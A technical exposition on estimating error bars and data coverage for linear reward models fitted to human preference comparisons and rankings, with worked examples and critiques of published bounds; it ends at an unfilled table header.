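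### Error bars for one reward difference

A developer usually wants to know whether one particular answer is better than another. Let v be the difference between their features. The estimated reward difference is ⟨θ̂, v⟩, and its large-sample 95% confidence interval is

⟨θ̂, v⟩ ± 1.96 √(vᵀ𝓘̂⁻¹v/n),

where 𝓘̂ is the Fisher information with θ̂ plugged in for θ*. This needs no γ, B or unspecified constant.

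In the earlier example with 1,000 judgments, the interval for the correctness weight is 2.10 ± 0.20. For the length weight, with 10 relevant judgments, it is 0.41 ± 1.27. This interval includes both zero and the true value of −0.5, so the data are not enough to determine whether the weight is positive or negative.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) derives such intervals for a linear reward, in a model that also lets the reliability of the labels vary from person to person. In simulations with three reward weights and two reliability weights, nominal 95% intervals for the rewards of four chosen responses contained the true value 92–94% of the time with 200 comparisons and about 95% of the time with 600.

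They then fitted the model to PRISM, using 42,306 comparisons (a fifth of them held out) and 2,048 features from a frozen language model. For two reviews of a science fiction film, the estimated rewards were 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval for the difference was −1.14 to 1.18. For two answers to a request for a Bloody Mary recipe, the rewards were 1.445 and −0.101, and the interval was 0.38 to 2.71. They also compared two language models on 805 prompts, counting a prompt as a tie if the interval included zero. One model's win rate was 50.4%, or six more wins than losses.

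These intervals ignore the correlation between the errors in the two estimated rewards, which both come from the same θ̂. Liu, Lu and Sun add the two variances on the grounds that different language models wrote the answers independently, but any error the rewards share cancels in their difference. In the 1,000-judgment example, the correct interval for the reward difference between two equally long answers with features (0.8, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.9) is 0.42 ± 0.04, because the uncertain length weight doesn't affect the difference. Adding the variances gives 0.42 ± 1.62. The half-width is about 1.16 in both PRISM examples, although the pairs have little in common, as one would expect if a component shared by all answers dominated the variances. The correct intervals may well be narrower, and some of the reported ties may be real differences in reward.

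The simulations also provide little evidence about the PRISM fit, because they had at least 40 comparisons per weight and PRISM had about 17. Liu, Lu and Sun also formed the PRISM pairs from scores that each person gave to several answers, so pairs from the same prompt are not independent.

When the choice model is wrong or the labels are dependent, the Fisher formula gives the wrong width. The sandwich covariance replaces 𝓘̂⁻¹ with 𝓘̂⁻¹J𝓘̂⁻¹, where

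J = (1/n) Σ_i (o_i − σ(⟨θ̂, z_i⟩))² z_i z_iᵀ.

J measures the noise using the actual residuals rather than the model. If the model is right, J and 𝓘̂ are nearly equal. To allow for dependence among comparisons by the same annotator, one adds up the vectors (o_i − σ(⟨θ̂, z_i⟩)) z_i within each annotator and builds J from those sums. With InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors, however, the estimate would rest on only about 40 independent sums. Zhu and colleagues use a sandwich covariance for rankings split into pairs, where pairs from the same ranking are dependent. The sandwich covariance corrects only the interval's width. The interval is still centered on the best-fitting linear reward, which may differ from the true one.

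The bootstrap gives a similar result. We draw n comparisons from the data with replacement, refit θ̂, repeat this several hundred times, and measure the spread of ⟨θ̂, v⟩. If labels from the same annotator are correlated, we draw annotators instead and keep all of each one's comparisons together. Refitting a linear head on stored features takes little compute, so the bootstrap is practical, but it doesn't correct a wrong model either.

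Each of these intervals covers one difference chosen in advance. A developer who looks at many answers and reports only the largest gap needs a wider one. To cover every possible v at once with 95% probability, we must replace 1.96 with the square root of a chi-square quantile. For 4,096 features this square root is about 65, which makes the interval 33 times as wide. If only a limited set of comparisons matters, the interval doesn't have to widen as much. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) constructs joint intervals for the differences between a fixed set of language models on a given prompt and turns them into confidence intervals for the models' ranks.

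*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) does not rely on a parametric choice model. It starts from any flexible estimate of the winning probabilities and corrects it with the observed prediction errors, each divided by the probability that the pair was selected for comparison. The corrected estimate is asymptotically normal and has the lowest possible large-sample variance. But it estimates summaries over many prompts, such as a language model's overall score, rather than the reward of a single answer. Rarely selected pairs also make it noisy, because their errors receive large weights.

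Liu, Shi and Sun regard valid inference for reward models as a largely open problem when developers choose comparisons adaptively and annotators differ.

### When the labels separate

The formulas above assume that the MLE exists without the limit B. It doesn't if the labels are linearly separable, meaning that some direction u predicts every label correctly, with ⟨u, z_i⟩ positive whenever the first response won and negative whenever it lost. Scaling u up then always improves the fit, so the estimate grows without bound. Separation can also affect a single feature. If the longer response had won all 10 length comparisons in the example, the estimated length weight would have been infinite.

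Separation becomes likely when d is a sizable fraction of n. *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression* (2017) shows that if the labels are coin flips, the MLE is finite when d/n is below 1/2 and infinite when it is above. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, also prove a sharp threshold for Gaussian covariates when the labels carry signal. Stronger signal lowers the threshold, since more predictable labels are easier to separate. According to *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020), correlations among the features do not affect the threshold. With 4,096 features, a developer would need more than 8,192 comparisons for a finite estimate to be likely.

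Limiting θ̂ to the ball of radius B keeps it finite, and the finite-sample bound still holds. But the estimate then lies on the boundary of the ball, where the normal approximation behind the intervals is no longer valid. The bootstrap fails at an even smaller d/n because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct comparisons. With pure-noise labels, nearly every refit gives an infinite estimate once d/n exceeds about 0.32, even if the original estimate was finite.

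*Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) describes a linear program that checks a data set for separation. A data set that passes can still give unreliable intervals, because the MLE tends to exaggerate reward differences and give overconfident probabilities when the data are nearly separated. The same paper cites corrections by Sur and Candès (2019) and by Zhao and colleagues (2022) for cases where d/n is not small but the MLE still exists.

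### When fewer than d directions matter

The number of features often overstates the difficulty of the problem. The safest reduction uses only the eigenvalues s_j of Σ_D. In the proof of the upper bound, the noise term is really the sum

d_λ = Σ_j s_j/(s_j + λ),

which Zhu and colleagues round up to d. This sum is the effective dimension. It counts a direction as nearly 1 if its eigenvalue is far above λ and as nearly 0 if it is far below. Keeping it gives

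‖Δ‖_A ≤ (√3/γ) √((d_λ + log(1/δ))/n) + 2B√λ.

If the eigenvalues of the 4,096 features fall off as 1/j² and sum to 4, and each term is allowed half of the target error of 0.1, then the second term, 2B√λ, requires λ = 0.000625. The effective dimension d_λ is then about 97, and the required number of comparisons drops from 112 million to 11 million. The developer can compute d_λ before collecting any labels. However, more data cannot reduce the second term unless λ shrinks too, and that term relies on the limit B being correct. Errors in the neglected directions can still be large.

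Sparsity is a stronger assumption, under which only k of the d weights in θ* are nonzero, but we don't know which. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, show that the best possible squared error is then of order k·log(d/k)/n. With k = 100 and d = 4,096, k·log(d/k) is about 371, which is about 11 times smaller than d. However, the explicit constants in their bound more than cancel this gain, and in the sample-size calculation above the bound would require about 250 million comparisons. The estimator that achieves the bound also has to search through every set of k features, which is infeasible.

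The practical alternative adds an ℓ1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. For this method, Yao and colleagues prove a squared error bound of order √(k·log(d)/n) in general, and k·log(d)/n if the features are not too strongly correlated. Their condition for the faster rate is stricter than it looks, because it implies that every feature has a mean square of at least 1/2 across the comparisons. The eigenvalues therefore sum to at least d/2, so with 2,048 features, some feature difference must have a norm of at least 32. The bound on reward differences grows with that norm, which makes the worst-case γ extremely close to zero. The faster rate is therefore of little use for feature vectors of bounded length unless one can show in some other way that the reward differences stay moderate.

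Yao and colleagues also tried the penalty on real comparisons, training only a linear head on the 2,048 features of a frozen Llama-3.2-1B. It raised accuracy on held-out pairs by at least 3%. On one data set it kept about 4.5% of the weights when trained on 800 comparisons and 7.5% when trained on 3,200, or roughly 92 and 154 features. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that human preferences are sparse. With 2,048 features, the labels are almost certainly separable at 800 comparisons and, by the coin-flip threshold, probably separable at 3,200, so any penalty might have helped. Sparsity also depends on the coordinates. A reward that uses one direction in the hidden state may need all 2,048 weights if that direction doesn't line up with the network's individual units.

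Low rank is the corresponding assumption when the parameter is a matrix. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a personalized reward in which a matrix links the features of a person to those of a response. With 38 personal features and 2,048 response features, the matrix has 77,824 entries, but if its rank is 3, it has only 6,249 free parameters. If people's tastes differ in more than about three ways, a rank-3 model's fitted rewards will be wrong for some people however many comparisons the developer collects.

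## Checking which reward directions the data cover

Knowing that the error is 0.1 in the data-covariance norm does not settle how far off the reward difference between two particular answers is. To find out, let v be the difference between the two answers' features, and write A = Σ_D + λI and Δ = θ̂ − θ* as before. Since ⟨v, Δ⟩ = ⟨A^(−1/2)v, A^(1/2)Δ⟩, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|⟨v, θ̂ − θ*⟩| ≤ √(vᵀ(Σ_D + λI)⁻¹v) · ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_A.

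The first factor, the coverage of v, depends on the pair of answers, and a small value means good coverage. The second factor, the norm error, is the same for every pair. Coverage depends on which pairs people compare but not on which answers they choose, so a developer can compute it before paying for any labels. The inequality holds for every v at once, including a v chosen after seeing the labels.

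Dividing n by the squared coverage gives roughly the number of direct comparisons of this pair that would be as informative about it as the full dataset. For example, if n_v of the n comparisons have z equal to v and the rest are orthogonal to v, then with λ near 0 the squared coverage is n/n_v, and the division gives n_v.

### Two features and 1,000 comparisons

The earlier data set has 990 pairs that differ only in correctness, z = (1, 0), and 10 that differ only in length, z = (0, 1). If the rewards in each pair are now nearly equal, the slope of the logistic function is about 1/4 everywhere, and the standard errors of the two weights are 2/√990, or 0.064, and 2/√10, or 0.63. These are the coverages, √(1/0.99), or 1.005, and √(1/0.01), or 10, multiplied by 2/√n.

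This tenfold difference does not appear in the data-covariance norm because the eigenvalues cancel, as in the proof of the bound. Correctness and length each contribute 4/n = 0.004 to the expected squared norm, so the typical norm error is √0.008, or 0.089. The directional inequality recovers the difference by converting this norm error into a bound of 0.090 for correctness and 0.89 for length.

Both figures are √2 times the standard error, because the inequality covers the case where the whole norm error lies along v. With d features the factor is √d, which is 64 for 4,096 features. The inequality therefore gives a poor error bar for a single pair chosen in advance, and the large-sample interval is better. But when rewards are nearly equal, the two methods rank pairs in the same order.

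A small difference along a poorly covered direction can add as much uncertainty as a large difference along a well-covered one. If two answers differ by one unit of correctness and 0.1 units of length, the squared coverage is 1.01 + 1. The second term comes from length, which therefore accounts for about half of the uncertainty.

### A feature that never varies

If we add a third feature, politeness, and the two responses in every comparison are equally polite, Σ_D has eigenvalues 0.99, 0.01 and 0. It then has no inverse, so coverage is defined only because of the ridge term λ.

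| Feature | Coverage with λ = 0.004 | Coverage with λ = 0.00004 | Share of squared coverage due to ridge, λ = 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.003 | 1.005 | 0.4% |
| Length | 8.5 | 10.0 | 29% |
| Politeness | 15.8 | 158 | 100% |

The value of 15.8 for politeness is 1/√λ, the value when the data contain no information about a direction, so comparing it with the 8.5 for length understates how much worse the coverage is. It also doesn't give a useful bound, because the norm bound contains the term 2B√λ, and multiplying that by 1/√λ gives 2B, a limit that held before anyone collected data.

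So far λ has only set the norm, but many developers also add a ridge penalty, often called weight decay, to the loss itself. In this example, a penalty of (λ/8)‖θ‖² changes the Hessian from Σ_D/4 to A/4. The fitted politeness weight is then exactly 0, because the loss is flat in that direction and the penalty is smallest at 0. The length weight shrinks by about 29%, the same share as in the table. If people actually give politeness a weight of 1.5, the error in that weight is 1.5 whether the data contain a thousand comparisons or a million.

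Some methods of measuring uncertainty do not detect a lack of coverage at all. Every bootstrap resample also gives politeness a weight of 0, so the bootstrap standard error is 0 and the least certain weight appears to be the most certain. A Bayesian last layer does better because it treats the ridge penalty as a normal prior on the weights and reports a posterior standard deviation, which here is 2/√n times the coverage. For politeness this is 1.0, the same as the prior standard deviation, which correctly shows that the data added no information about that weight, although the value 1.0 itself depends on the choice of λ. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model provides no uncertainty estimate, while a Bayesian last layer provides one with a single forward pass and a matrix-vector product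 of order d².

In a neural network, a missing direction will seldom line up with a single feature, so a scan of the features one at a time can fail to find it. For any v, the share of the squared coverage that comes from the ridge is

λ·vᵀA⁻²v / (vᵀA⁻¹v).

A cruder check is to recompute the coverage with a much smaller λ. If the coverage rises in proportion to 1/√λ, as it does for politeness, the data contain no information about that direction.

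### Why the smallest eigenvalue is seldom useful

A single number could in principle replace all these directional checks. If s_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_D, then ΔᵀΣ_DΔ ≥ s_min‖Δ‖₂², and so

‖θ̂ − θ*‖₂ ≤ √(ΔᵀΣ_DΔ) / √s_min.

This bounds the error for every v of a given length. Some theorems assume that s_min is not too small. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), for example, calls such a condition uniform coverage. The bound is crude even in the two-feature example, because it gives the correctness weight the same tenfold inflation as the length weight. With politeness included, s_min is 0 and there is no bound.

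The Euclidean error bound is uninformative for language-model features. Let d = 4,096 and L = B = 1, so that the eigenvalues sum to at most 4 and any two allowed parameters are at most 2 apart. Suppose the data-covariance norm of the error is 0.1. In the best case, where the eigenvalues are all equal and sum to 4, the Euclidean bound is 3.2, which is larger than the bound of 2 that holds without any data. The bound is 9.5 if the eigenvalues fall off as 1/j and about 263 if they fall off as 1/j².

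Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured the covariance of the last token's hidden state in the OLMo and Pythia families of open models and found that its eigenvalues decay as a power law. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) also uses a power law to model activations inside the feed-forward layers. Both papers concern the features themselves, but subtracting one response's features from another's removes whatever the two share, so the spectrum of Σ_D can look different and has to be measured on the actual pairs.

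An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that low-variance directions can carry useful information. They kept only the 50 highest-variance directions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, and its accuracy on a science quiz fell from 97% to 31%. When they removed those 50 directions and kept the rest, accuracy stayed at 97%. The experiment didn't test a reward model, but what people care about in an answer could also lie in directions that barely vary in the data.

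### When each item has its own score

Coverage is easiest to picture in the earlier case where every item has its own score and Σ_D is the Laplacian of the comparison graph. For any vector u,

uᵀΣ_Du = Σ_{j<k} w_jk (u_j − u_k)²,

where w_jk is the share of comparisons that are between items j and k. The sum is zero only if u is constant within each connected group of items, which is why the comparisons must link all the items. If the graph falls into two pieces, no number of comparisons within the pieces can show which piece is better. Responses to different prompts usually form separate pieces, but a policy never has to choose between them.

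Connectivity makes the scores identifiable, but the estimate can still be infinite. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, cite Ford's 1957 result that the MLE is finite and unique exactly when a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. If an item has won all its comparisons, no chain leads to it, and this failure is the graph version of the separation problem.

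How well the graph is connected matters too. Shah and colleagues calculate the spectral gap, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, for several graphs with d items and evenly spread comparisons. It is 2/(d − 1) for a complete graph, where people compare every pair, and 1/(d − 1) for a star, where they compare every item with one central item. For a path, where they compare each item only with its neighbors, it is of order 1/d³. The table uses 100 items, 9,900 comparisons and nearly equal rewards.

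| Graph | Comparisons per linked pair | Spectral gap | Standard error, linked pair | Standard error, worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2 | 0.020 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Star | 100 | 0.010 | 0.20 | 0.28 (two outer items) |
| Path | 100 | 0.00001 | 0.20 | 1.99 (the two ends) |

An electrical analogy explains these numbers. If each comparison is a wire with a resistance of 1, the squared coverage of a pair, divided by n, is the resistance between the two items. The two ends of the path are 99 links apart, and the resistances of the links add up. In the complete graph, two items share only 2 direct comparisons, but they are also connected by 98 routes through a third item. Each route is equivalent to one more direct comparison, which brings the total to 100.

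Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that, with many comparisons per link, the square root of the resistance determines how the error depends on the graph, up to logarithmic factors and the spread of the scores. The spectral gap gives a looser bound. For the path, it limits the standard error of any pair to 9.0, but the true maximum is 1.99. For a barbell, which is two fully compared groups joined by a chain, the paper reports that an earlier eigenvalue-based bound grew as d^3.5, while the new one grows as √d.

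The ordering also appeared in experiments with people. Shah and colleagues had 140 paid online workers per task compare the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs, or distances between cities. They assigned each worker to one of five graphs. The complete graph generally gave the smallest errors, and the path graph gave the largest.

Resistance describes the random error when there are enough data. Han and colleagues show what else can go wrong in finite samples. In the notation used here, and leaving out constants that depend on the range of the rewards, their bound on the error for a pair is

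coverage × √(log d / n) + (log d)² / (n × spectral gap).

The second term comes from the curvature of the logistic function and is the same for all pairs. Their theorem needs n times the gap to be well above (log d)², which is 21 for 100 items. In the table, this product is 200 for the complete graph, 100 for the star and 0.1 for the path, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the path. (The path's standard errors are still about right, because its estimates are just sums of separate log odds.)

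The second term can also dominate for a pair whose coverage is excellent. Suppose people never compare two items directly but compare each of them m times with every item on a growing list. As the list grows, the resistance between the two items shrinks but the second term does not, because each added item brings a new unknown score. Han and colleagues prove that their bound is tight up to logarithmic factors for graphs of this kind.

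All of this relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption that reward differences add up along a chain. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (Pananjady, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies models that assume only an order among the items. In one of them, the better item wins with the same probability however much better it is. Under that model, even unlimited comparisons in a star show only which items are better than the central one, not how the items on either side of it are ordered. An estimated reward difference therefore depends more on the choice model when it relies more on indirect comparisons.

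### Measure differences, not raw features

Coverage is meaningful only for a difference between responses to the same prompt. In the earlier example from Zhu and colleagues, the two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The squared coverage of the raw feature vector (1, 1) is 1/λ + 1/(1 + λ), which grows without limit as λ shrinks. The squared coverage of the difference (0, 1) is 1/(1 + λ), which is never more than 1. When λ is small, the raw vector makes the first response look very uncertain, even though the data cover the difference, which is all that matters for choosing between the two responses.

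Zhu and colleagues therefore subtract a reference vector from all features before they compute coverage. They suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. With many prompts, though, one fixed vector removes only what all the prompts have in common. It is safer to subtract the features of another response to the same prompt, such as one from the model before reinforcement learning.

The matrix should sum zzᵀ over pairs of responses. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) compute a coverage measure from a trained reward model's last layer and report that it tracks the gap between true and estimated rewards in a synthetic test. They also subtract reference responses when they train the policy. However, their matrix sums φφᵀ over individual responses, so a direction can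 appear well covered even if the two responses in every pair have the same component along it.

The same example shows how misleading this can be once the third response, with features (0, 0), becomes available. The data don't determine how it compares with (1, 0). Yet with n comparisons and a negligible ridge term, the matrix used by Zhang and colleagues gives this difference an uncertainty proportional to √(1/n), which falls as labels are added even though they carry no information about the difference. With Σ_D, the coverage is 1/√λ and the ridge share is 100%.

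### Why held-out accuracy cannot reveal poor coverage

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it predicts the human choice on held-out pairs. If those pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, they vary in the same directions. An error in a direction that is rare in the data then affects few of the predictions, and an error in a direction missing from the data affects none.

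In the original two-feature example, with true weights (2, −0.5), the fitted length weight had the wrong sign. This lowers expected accuracy from 62% to 38% on pairs that differ in length, but only one pair in a hundred does, so overall accuracy falls only from 87.8% to 87.6%. Chance alone moves accuracy on a held-out set of 1,000 pairs by about one percentage point, so detecting the length error would take a far larger set. If politeness never varies within a pair, no held-out set of any size would reveal an error in the politeness weight.

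The standard error for a linked pair is 0.20 in all three graphs, so held-out comparisons along the same links could not distinguish the path from the complete graph. The tenfold difference appears only for pairs that nobody compared.

In a related setting, Li and colleagues fine-tuned successive pretraining checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Models fine-tuned from later checkpoints had lower loss on held-out examples of that data but higher loss on AlpacaFarm, a different data set. Li and colleagues fine-tuned whole models rather than fitting linear rewards, so coverage need not be the cause.

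### The sample covariance and the population covariance

Σ_D is the average of zzᵀ over the collected pairs, so it is known exactly. It is the right matrix for the error of an estimate already fitted to those pairs. The population covariance, E[zzᵀ], is the average over all pairs the same source could produce, and it matters for predictions about new pairs from that source. If a policy is deployed, the average of zzᵀ over the pairs it will produce matters for that policy.

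With many features, the eigenvalues of Σ_D can differ greatly from the population eigenvalues. Suppose the population eigenvalues are all equal and a developer collects 10,000 pairs with 4,096 features. By a standard result in random matrix theory, the eigenvalues of Σ_D will range from about 0.13 to 2.7 times the true value. The data set then covers some directions less well than others by chance, even though the source covers them all equally.

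The training pairs also look better covered than new pairs from the same source. Their average squared coverage is tr(A⁻¹Σ_D), which equals the effective dimension d_λ and is at most d. If λ is near 0 and the features are normally distributed, the average for new pairs is nd/(n − d − 1), or about 1.7d here. Held-out pairs are therefore the right baseline for the policy's pairs, because even new pairs from the same source would look poorly covered next to the training pairs.

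Zolnouri and Cayci give a condition under which it makes little difference whether coverage is computed from the sample or the population. If the regularized sample covariance is within a relative error ε of its population counterpart, sample coverage is at most 1/√(1 − ε) times population coverage. For ε = 0.2, it is at most 12% higher.

A simple test is to split the data in half and see whether both halves give the same leading directions. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) applies this test to the covariance of gradients in language models. With 200 text samples, about 100 directions seemed to account for 95% of the variance in three larger models, but the leading directions were not stable between halves, so the paper does not treat that number as a property of the population. Li and colleagues say their spectral measures require about 10,000 samples.

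### A procedure

The whole check needs stored features and linear algebra, and no new labels.

1. Compute z for every training pair, then Σ_D and its eigenvalues. Count how many eigenvalues exceed λ, and repeat the calculation on each half of the data. If responses to the same prompt appear in several pairs, keep them in the same half.
2. Sample prompts like those the deployed policy will receive. For each, take one response from the policy and one from the reference model, and a second response from the policy as well. Compute the feature differences v. Before a policy exists, the highest-scoring of several responses from the starting model can stand in for it. Repeat the step during training, because the policy will move towards whatever the reward model scores highly.
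3. Compute the coverage √(vᵀA⁻¹v) of each difference. After one inversion of A, each takes about d² multiplications, or 17 million for 4,096 features.
4. Do the same for held-out comparison pairs and compare the two distributions, especially their upper tails. In the two-feature example, the root-mean-square coverage of held-out pairs is 1.4. If the policy mostly chooses between equally correct answers that differ by a unit of length, it is 10. Dividing each coverage by the length of v shows whether the policy's responses lie in new directions or are just further apart.
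5. Compute the ridge share for each v, and recompute the coverage with λ a hundred times smaller. Flag every pair for which the ridge supplies more than, say, half of the squared coverage. For those pairs the estimated reward difference reflects the penalty or the starting weights more than anyone's choices.

If many comparisons are lopsided, the estimated Fisher information 𝓘̂ should replace Σ_D in these steps, with λ/4 in place of λ to keep the scale comparable. A comparison whose rewards differ by 3 carries less than a fifth of the information of an evenly matched one, so the data can determine a direction poorly even if its eigenvalue in Σ_D is large.

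Reading some of the flagged pairs can show the developer which comparisons are missing. If the pairs share a recognizable feature, such as one answer refusing and the other complying, the developer can shift part of the labelling budget to comparisons of that kind. Without those labels, the reward model's preference between the two answers is a guess, and the harm from a wrong guess depends on how often the policy acts on it.

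## Rankings of several responses: fit them whole or split them into pairs

So far every label has come from a separate pair of responses. The InstructGPT contractors instead ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. A developer can fit the reward to whole rankings, or split them into pairs and run the same logistic regression as before. Splitting requires weaker assumptions about how people rank, but when the rewards are nearly equal, it loses about 6% of the information in a ranking of four and 12% in a ranking of nine. The main danger of splitting is that the error bars will be too narrow if the developer treats the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine as independent labels.

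### Two likelihoods for the same ranking

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best of the K responses, then the best of the remaining K − 1, and so on, each time choosing a response with probability proportional to exp(reward). If r₍₁₎, …, r₍K₎ are the rewards in ranked order, best first, the ranking has probability

Π_{j=1}^{K−1} exp(r₍ⱼ₎) / (exp(r₍ⱼ₎) + … + exp(r₍K₎)).

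For K = 2 this is the Bradley–Terry model. With a linear reward, the negative logarithm of the product is convex in θ, so the full likelihood is no harder to optimize than a logistic regression.

Splitting replaces this expression with the product of σ(r₍ⱼ₎ − r₍ₖ₎) over all K(K−1)/2 pairs with j < k. Zhu and colleagues analyze both versions and identify the split version as the one InstructGPT uses.

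The split product is not a correct probability for a ranking. Suppose three responses A, B and C are equally good. The Plackett–Luce model gives each of the six possible orders a probability of 1/6. The split product gives each order (1/2)³ = 1/8, so the six sum to only 3/4. The remaining 1/4 is the probability of the two cycles (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse), which no ranking can contain.

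### Why splitting still finds the right weights

Adding independent Gumbel noise to each reward and sorting the noisy scores also generates a Plackett–Luce ranking. Saha and Gopalan (2018) describe the choice of a winner this way in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*. Which of two responses ranks higher depends only on their own noisy scores, so the probability is σ(r_i − r_j) whatever else is on the list. Each pair's outcome minus its true probability therefore has mean zero, and so does the gradient of the split loss at θ*. Because the loss is convex, its minimizer approaches θ* as the number of rankings grows, provided the pairs' feature differences cover every direction.

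Two pairs from the same ranking are independent if they have no response in common, but pairs that share a response are dependent because they also share its noise. If A beat B, A's noise was probably high, so A is more likely to have beaten C too. With equal rewards, the probability that A beat C rises from 1/2 to 2/3 once we know that A beat B.

Han and Xu (2023), in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*, prove consistency when each item has its own score, the number of items grows, and the lists stay short. They show that the scores from the split fit make each item's expected rank equal its average observed rank. Dependence within a ranking does not bias this average and changes only its variance, because the average is taken over separate rankings.

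All of this requires the developer to use every pair. Keeping only the best and worst response from each ranking introduces a bias. Suppose A has reward 1 and B and C have reward 0. Among the rankings in which A and B take first and last place, A is first about five times as often as B, so the log odds are 1.62 although the true reward difference is 1. This happens because two responses are more likely to be the pair kept when the better one ranks higher.

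### What the published bounds can and cannot compare

Let n now count rankings, and let Σ_D average z zᵀ over all the pairs inside them. For split fitting, Zhu and colleagues prove the same bound as for one pair per prompt, with the noise term (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) under the root. For the full likelihood, d + log(1/δ) is multiplied by K⁴, and γ shrinks to e^(−4LB). If these bounds were the actual errors, ranking K = 9 responses would be no better than comparing two, and fitting the ranking whole would make the error √(K⁴) = 81 times larger.

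Neither conclusion follows, because a loose proof gives a large upper bound even for a good estimator. To show that one estimator is more accurate than another, we need either their actual errors or a lower bound on one's error that exceeds the upper bound on the other's. Zhu and colleagues suspect that their analysis of the full likelihood is loose in K.

They also give the large-sample covariances, which do allow a comparison. The full likelihood has covariance 𝓘⁻¹/n, where 𝓘 is the Fisher information per ranking. Splitting has a sandwich covariance, which is never smaller than that of the full likelihood if the Plackett–Luce model is correct. Their printed formula for 𝓘 omits a factor of 1/2 that appears in the Hessian in their proof. With K = 2 the two methods are identical, yet the printed formulas would give the full likelihood half the variance of the split one. Computing the efficiency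 gain from these formulas therefore requires restoring the factor first.

### A faulty step in the proof, and how to repair it

The published proof for the full likelihood follows the five steps of the pairwise proof but makes an error in bounding the gradient. As before, ‖g‖²_{A⁻¹} = VᵀMV with M = (1/n²)XA⁻¹Xᵀ, but V now has nK(K−1)/2 entries, one for each pair in each ranking. Zhu and colleagues replace M with the larger matrix (K²/n)I, which gives the upper bound (K²/n)‖V‖². They then bound ‖V‖² by a constant times K²(d + log(1/δ)).

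The claimed bound on ‖V‖² cannot be right, because ‖V‖² is a sum of nK(K−1)/2 squares and grows with n. For K = 2 and equal rewards, every entry of V is 1/2 or −1/2, so ‖V‖² = n/4. With 33,000 comparisons, that is 8,250, while the claimed bound for 10 features and δ = 5% is about 52 times a constant that should not depend on n. With the correct size of ‖V‖², the bound on the gradient no longer shrinks as the number of rankings grows.

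A trace bound repairs the step. Instead of replacing M with a multiple of the identity, we keep it and use XᵀX = n·(K(K−1)/2)·Σ_D. The trace of M is then at most K(K−1)d/(2n), and its largest eigenvalue is at most K(K−1)/(2n). The entries of V within one ranking have absolute values that sum to at most K, so V is sub-Gaussian with τ² = K². The tail inequality from the pairwise proof then gives

‖g‖²_{A⁻¹} ≤ 3K³(K−1)(d + log(1/δ))/(2n).

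This restores the published factor of K⁴, so the theorem stands even though its printed proof does not.

We can also reduce the factor by tracking the noise for each response rather than for each pair. Each of the K − 1 choices in a ranking adds to the gradient the features of the chosen response minus their expected value. Written as a vector of weights on the K responses, the ranking's total noise is sub-Gaussian with τ² = (K−1)/2, and the largest eigenvalue of the corresponding matrix is at most (K−1)/(2n). The bound on ‖g‖²_{A⁻¹} becomes 3(K−1)²(d + log(1/δ))/(4n), which has (K−1)² in place of K⁴. For nine responses, this reduces the factor in the error bound from 81 to 8.

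For split fitting, a similar refinement gives a bound that improves with K. If K is even, we can arrange the pairs like a round-robin tournament, with K − 1 rounds of K/2 pairs each. No response appears twice in a round, so the surprises within a round are independent. Combining the rounds with Hölder's inequality shows that V is sub-Gaussian with τ² = (K−1)/4, whereas Zhu and colleagues use K(K−1)/2. The remaining steps are unchanged and yield

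‖θ̂ − θ*‖_A ≤ (√6/γ) √( (d + log(1/δ))/(Kn) ) + 2B√λ.

For K = 2 this is the earlier pairwise bound, and for odd K, K − 1 replaces the K under the root. The bound on the error from noise falls as 1/√K, so ranking more responses helps.

### How many comparisons a ranking is worth

We can calculate the large-sample efficiency exactly when all rewards are equal. Give each of the K responses its own feature, so that θ is just a list of K rewards. Leaving aside a constant added to all of them, the information per ranking is the same in every direction, and it equals

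1 − (H_K − 1)/(K − 1) for the full likelihood, with H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, and

3K/(4(K + 1)) for splitting.

The first formula adds up the information from each choice. A choice among R equally good responses has total information 1 − 1/R, spread over K − 1 directions, and R runs from K down to 2. The second formula gives the information as the squared curvature of the split loss divided by the variance of its gradient. Each pair has slope 1/4, so the curvature is K/4. A response's number of wins is equally likely to be anything from 0 to K − 1, so the variance of the gradient is K(K+1)/12.

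When rewards are equal, the ratio of the two methods' information is the same for any linear features, not only when each response has its own, because the same feature matrix multiplies both. We can therefore express a ranking of K responses as an equivalent number of independent comparisons, each between two responses drawn at random from such a list. That number is 2(K − H_K) for the full likelihood and 3K(K−1)/(2(K+1)) for splitting.

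| Responses ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Worth in comparisons, full likelihood | Worth in comparisons, split | Efficiency of splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
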